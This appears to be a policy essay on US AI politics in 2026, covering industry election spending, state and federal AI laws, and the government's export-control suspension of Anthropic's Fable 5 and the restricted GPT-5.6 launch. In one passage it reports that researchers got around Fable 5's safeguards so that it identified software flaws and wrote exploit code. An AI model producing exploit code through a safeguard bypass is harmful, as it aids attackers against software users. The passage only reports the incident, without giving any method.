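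An article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu counted 25 primary winners among Leading the Future's 28 candidates, with two still to face voters. Such rates are a poor measure of influence, as White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* with the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent, but it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

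The biggest election contest over AI was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, the sponsor of an AI safety law, and he lost. But Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. The result therefore doesn't show that industry spending defeats candidates who support AI regulation, or that voters rejected regulation.

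In November, Leading the Future's affiliates lost the competitive race they had spent the most on, for the South Carolina Senate seat. They spent $4.8 million there by Stan's figures, while *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the amount at nearly $4.1 million. Candidates backed by crypto or AI money lost nine of the 12 competitive races that had a result by the next morning. Most of that money came from the crypto industry, which spent $64 million on a single Senate race in Ohio, so the nine losses are little evidence of how AI money fared.

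The results also don't show that AI money drove voters away. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress, and most Republicans supported by either AI camp lost along with the rest of their party. In Alabama, Public First spent $960,000 supporting a Republican in his primary, and he went on to lose too. Anger about data centres is easier to trace because people voted on the centres directly, rejecting them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

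Campaign money may influence legislators even when it doesn't decide an election. A state senator considering a safety bill knows that Bores faced an $8.1 million campaign, and may sponsor a milder bill or none. Nobody can count the bills that legislators chose not to write for this reason. But the threat has probably looked smaller since November. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the committees changing tactics after a backlash from both parties.

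### When companies asked for rules and bills grew stronger

Commercial interest doesn't always favour weaker rules. Anthropic negotiated changes to SB 1047 and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and in September 2025 it endorsed SB 53. A sincere reason for this is that, as the payoff table shows, a careful company gains when the law makes its rivals careful too. A less generous reason is that SB 53 mostly required what Anthropic was already doing. One test of sincerity is whether a company supports a rule that would burden it, such as an audit by a firm it doesn't choose. By that test, the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October 2026 counts against the company, since Hashim thinks the bill could make it harder to stop a dangerous release.

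In Congress, the attacks by AI agents and the warnings from employees in September 2026 did more for regulation than any company's support. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme for evaluating AI systems. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they argued that the attacks had removed any doubt about what agents could do and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". Later that autumn, Trahan's FRONTIER Act lost its override of stronger state laws, the provision Leading the Future most wanted from Congress. The draft SAFE AI Act added liability and public inspectors.

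This happened while the industry's committees still had tens of millions of dollars to spend. The companies' spending had been most effective on details that few voters followed, like New York's definition of an incident, and it had less influence once AI agents were in the news.

The stronger bills have not yet faced a floor vote. House committees had approved 11 AI bills by 17 September, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, so a company can stop one by persuading 41 senators. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act were also strongest before a governor had to decide whether to sign them.

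## How the institutions fare under political pressure

A president can cancel an AI rule in a day if it rests only on a predecessor's order, whereas companies usually need months of lobbying to weaken one. On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Donald Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. Biden's order had required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. Those requirements ended with the order because Congress had never made them law.

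Trump had promised to keep government out of the AI industry's way. But by the summer of 2026, his officials were deciding when particular models could be released to the general public, without any new law from Congress. Axios' *AI+ Government* called this a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in individual companies without clear rules.

### The order against state laws

The Trump administration first backed a ten-year moratorium on new state AI laws, but Congress left it out of two bills, according to Sidley's *Unpacking the December 11, 2025 Executive Order*. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025.

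A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump told federal agencies to put pressure on the states. The Justice Department would sue them, and the Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* estimates that about $21 billion was at stake. According to LawAI, other agencies were to look for grants they could withhold, and the Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal transparency standard that would override state ones.

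In April 2026, the administration's Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado over the state's law against discrimination by AI systems. The department argued that the law itself violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the first federal court challenge to a state AI law since the December order. According to FindKnowDo's *DOJ Seeks to Block Colorado AI Anti-Discrimination Law*, the state's attorney general agreed to a suspension of the law, which was due to take effect on 30 June. The administration was not solely responsible for the suspension, because xAI sued first and some people in Colorado were already trying to delay the law.

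California's and New York's rules on frontier models fared better, largely because they were statutes. California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after Trump's order, and New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the order works slowly because the Commerce Department must refer a law, the Justice Department must sue, and a judge must agree to block it. On 20 March the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). None of the three main frontier bills before Congress in December would override stronger state laws.

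### From Mythos to the June order

The administration's attitude to frontier models changed after Anthropic previewed Mythos, its hacking-capable model, to a limited group in April 2026. By early May, officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for reviewing new models. Some officials wanted the government to get first access but no power to block a release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The Commerce Department also announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month, Trump held back a draft order that included a 90-day review, and on 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for a voluntary review of up to 30 days.

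The text in the Federal Register places this review before release to "other trusted partners", though people often describe it as a review before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines these partners nor limits how long they can have exclusive access to a model. In principle, a developer and the government could agree to keep a model from the public indefinitely.

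The clause ruling out mandatory licensing is also narrow. It only stops officials from using that section of the order to create a licence, and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have by law. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its existing power over exports to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic without violating the order's wording.

### How the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline

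Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for a few trusted organisations working on cyber defence.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*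 (2026). It could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The department had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Officials can send one without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. According to the Lawfare article *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

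Export law fits online models poorly because a customer abroad receives only answers, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The regulation cited in the letter covers military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter restricted all foreign nationals and didn't identify any such use. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the letter also didn't mention cybersecurity.

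On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about weaknesses, and computing power for official tests.

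### OpenAI's limited launch and the secret framework

While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the limited launch as a short-term step and the best route to wider availability, but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

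| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Required a licence, three days after release | Made a request before release |
| Legal power used | Export controls | None |
| Restriction began | 12 June | 26 June |
| Who had access in the meantime | Nobody for two weeks, then approved organisations for Mythos 5 | A small group of partners |
| Restriction ended | 30 June, with Fable 5 back on 1 July | 9 July |
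| Length | 18 days | 13 days |

Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given GPT-5.6 the "green light", and its *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) confirms that the general release followed the next day.

Both cases came before the administration finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for. A White House official said on 3 August that it had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials told a handful of companies that the administration would not publish it. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished on 13 October.

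Much of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the August meeting or heard about it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. Officials from several parts of the government take part, and no single office is in charge.

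The framework also excludes open models, which gives developers an odd incentive to avoid the review by publishing a model's weights, a step they can't reverse. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported a day later that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document would keep changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the test but none to hide how the programme works. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported a worry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it.

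### Whether the cyber risk justified the response

The administration's case rests on a real danger. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable 5's safeguards. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only after the company refused. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the department had acted on its own risk evaluation. He said this kind of letter did not need review by other departments, S&P Global (2026) reported.

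Anthropic disputes how serious the weakness was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and said all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. It also said researchers at the Commerce Department's own CAISI agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

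Anthropic stood to benefit from these findings, but if they are right, taking Fable 5 offline did little to stop attackers, who could have used another model for the same task. Officials had good reason to investigate the Amazon report quickly, but they have not publicly explained why only Anthropic's models needed a licence, or why the company could not keep serving ordinary customers while it fixed the filter. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so an early review would not necessarily have prevented the dispute.

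### Whether it amounts to licensing

Under de facto licensing, companies wait for official approval although no law requires it. OpenAI's wait for approval in July fits that description. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step created one. The think tank leans left, but critics on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement de facto and "involuntary", and says that even the administration does not seem to know what a developer must do to get approval.

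When a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next company come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". This reply, from within the administration, is the best evidence that OpenAI had reason to expect consequences if it refused a request, even if it also wanted good relations with the White House.

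This arrangement gives developers most of the drawbacks of a licence without its main benefit. A licensed company knows what it had to prove and can usually rely on the approval until something changes. Anthropic worked with the government before launching Fable 5 and still lost the right to offer it three days later. The Trump administration's defenders can reply that informal requests are more flexible and that both restrictions ended within three weeks, much faster than a drug review.

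### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

People who suspect favouritism point to an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. In February 2026 the department labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on military systems. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred using its Claude models for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the label stopped the department and its partners from using Anthropic's products.

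The courts' rulings were mixed. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation, finding what the Brennan Center describes as an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. But the department had also made a second designation under a different statute, and in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that one while it considered the case. In June Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected Anthropic's request to change the label (Fortune, 2026). According to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*, the legal dispute was continuing in September and Anthropic was still selling to other parts of the government.

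Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein also notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. The Brennan Center says allies of the administration denied any link between the controls and the Pentagon dispute.

The evidence for retaliation in June is suggestive but incomplete. OpenAI, which was on better terms with the Pentagon, also faced a restriction. The warning about Fable 5 came from a company that wanted Anthropic to succeed, and the controls ended in less than three weeks. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order after its own. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had first refused a request, that refusal could explain the difference. A record of what officials asked each company, and when, would help settle the question.

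### How the power to stop a model becomes leverage

An official who can stop a dangerous model can also threaten to stop a safe one. The threat can work even if a court would eventually reject the order, because the company loses money while it waits.

In the earlier example, a company gained about $277 million by releasing a model 30 days early. If an official threatened to delay the release by 30 days, the company would save money by agreeing to any concession that cost less than that. If a judge could lift an unjustified order within seven days, the threat would put only about $65 million at risk.

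A government that vets AI models before release could make demands unrelated to safety. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that such a government could use its leverage to restrict speech. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly dictating a model's political content, or giving one party's national committee early access to a model before an election while refusing the other's. It also imagines a president blocking one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family has invested. These cases are hypothetical, but if the vetting framework were unpublished, outsiders would find it hard to discover that one had happened.

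Large developers may not object much to official discretion. According to Just Security's analysis, companies confident of their access to the White House could gain more from informal deals than from general rules, especially if they become "trusted partners" and smaller rivals don't. In an essay published days before the June letter, Amodei had asked for the government to be able to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism, but his company then became the first to face such a power without that protection.

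A weaker regulator would be harder to abuse, but it would also be less able to stop a model that really was dangerous. The Center for American Progress accepts this, saying that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to grant a temporary, conditional power to restrict models. Making the regulator independent would offer limited protection in the United States, since *Slaughter* lets the president fire the heads of most agencies that enforce the law.

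### Which safeguards would have changed the outcome

The table considers how five commonly proposed safeguards would probably have affected the main events of 2026.

| Safeguard | June export controls | GPT-5.6 request | August framework | Pentagon designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Harder to single out Anthropic | OpenAI would have known what to prove | Smaller companies could have prepared | Little effect on a dispute over contract terms |
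| 30-day limit | None, since they lasted 18 days | None, since it lasted 13 days | Could cap the period of partner-only access | Would have forced officials to renew it |
| Written reasons | Anthropic could have answered them | None unless the law covered requests | Officials would have had to explain each decision | Easier for a judge to assess |
| Court review | Useful only within days | No order to challenge | Useful once officials refused a release | Already had some effect |
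| Legislative override | Too slow | Too slow | Congress could have required publication | Possible, but the president could veto it |

Published criteria would probably have made the most difference in June. Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating ways around a model's safeguards, which could serve as a basis for such criteria. It rates each technique by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If officials had needed a high score on the first measure, they would have had to test rival models before acting. They might then have restricted nobody, or several companies at once. However, Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, so a regulator that adopted it unchanged would let companies set the standard for restricting their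 own products.

A 30-day limit would have changed little, because both restrictions ended well before then. A minimum notice period would have helped Anthropic more. With three days instead of 90 minutes, the company might have found a way to keep American customers connected or to block only the risky requests. But three days could be far too long if criminals were already using the model to attack hospitals, so officials would need an exception for attacks under way.

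Written reasons would have exposed the mismatch between the stated legal ground, which was military intelligence, and the apparent worry about hacking. They would also have made clear what Anthropic had to fix. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked for much of this information in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). Their 12 questions included whether other public models had the same ability, whether the developer had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide on restoring access. Individual members can't compel an answer. A law could require the Commerce Department to give the company its reasons with the order and send Congress a copy, with any classified details restricted to people cleared to see them.

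Courts can make officials take criteria and reasons seriously, but they had little chance to do so in June. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June over the export controls, and the government lifted them a week later. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from the main law under which judges review federal agencies, although companies can still challenge a decision as unconstitutional. The June executive order gives nobody a right to sue over how officials carry it out. A new statute would have to remove these obstacles and set a deadline for the judge. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests why the deadline matters, since the company won a ruling within about a month but the dispute was still unresolved six months later.

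A legislative override is the weakest of the five in an emergency. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't cancel an executive decision just by voting to. It must pass a law, which the president can veto, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress could avoid this problem by making every restriction expire after, say, 60 days unless Congress voted to extend it. That rule would not have affected the 18-day case, but it would stop the president from turning a temporary order against a model into a permanent ban without Congress's agreement.

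These protections could be combined. An official could halt a model immediately for 72 hours, but would have to give the company written reasons at the same time, based on published criteria. A judge would then have seven days to decide whether the halt could continue. Under this procedure, the government would have had until Monday 15 June to defend its order against Anthropic, and the judge would have ruled by 22 June, eight days before the controls ended. The evidence would have included CAISI's view of the safeguards from the start.

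The procedure would not have covered GPT-5.6, because OpenAI accepted the government's request and so had no order to challenge. To cover such cases, a law could require officials to record every request to delay or limit a release, send the record to Congress within a few days and publish it once the model is out. Companies could still agree to requests, but rivals and voters would be able to compare what the government had asked of each company.
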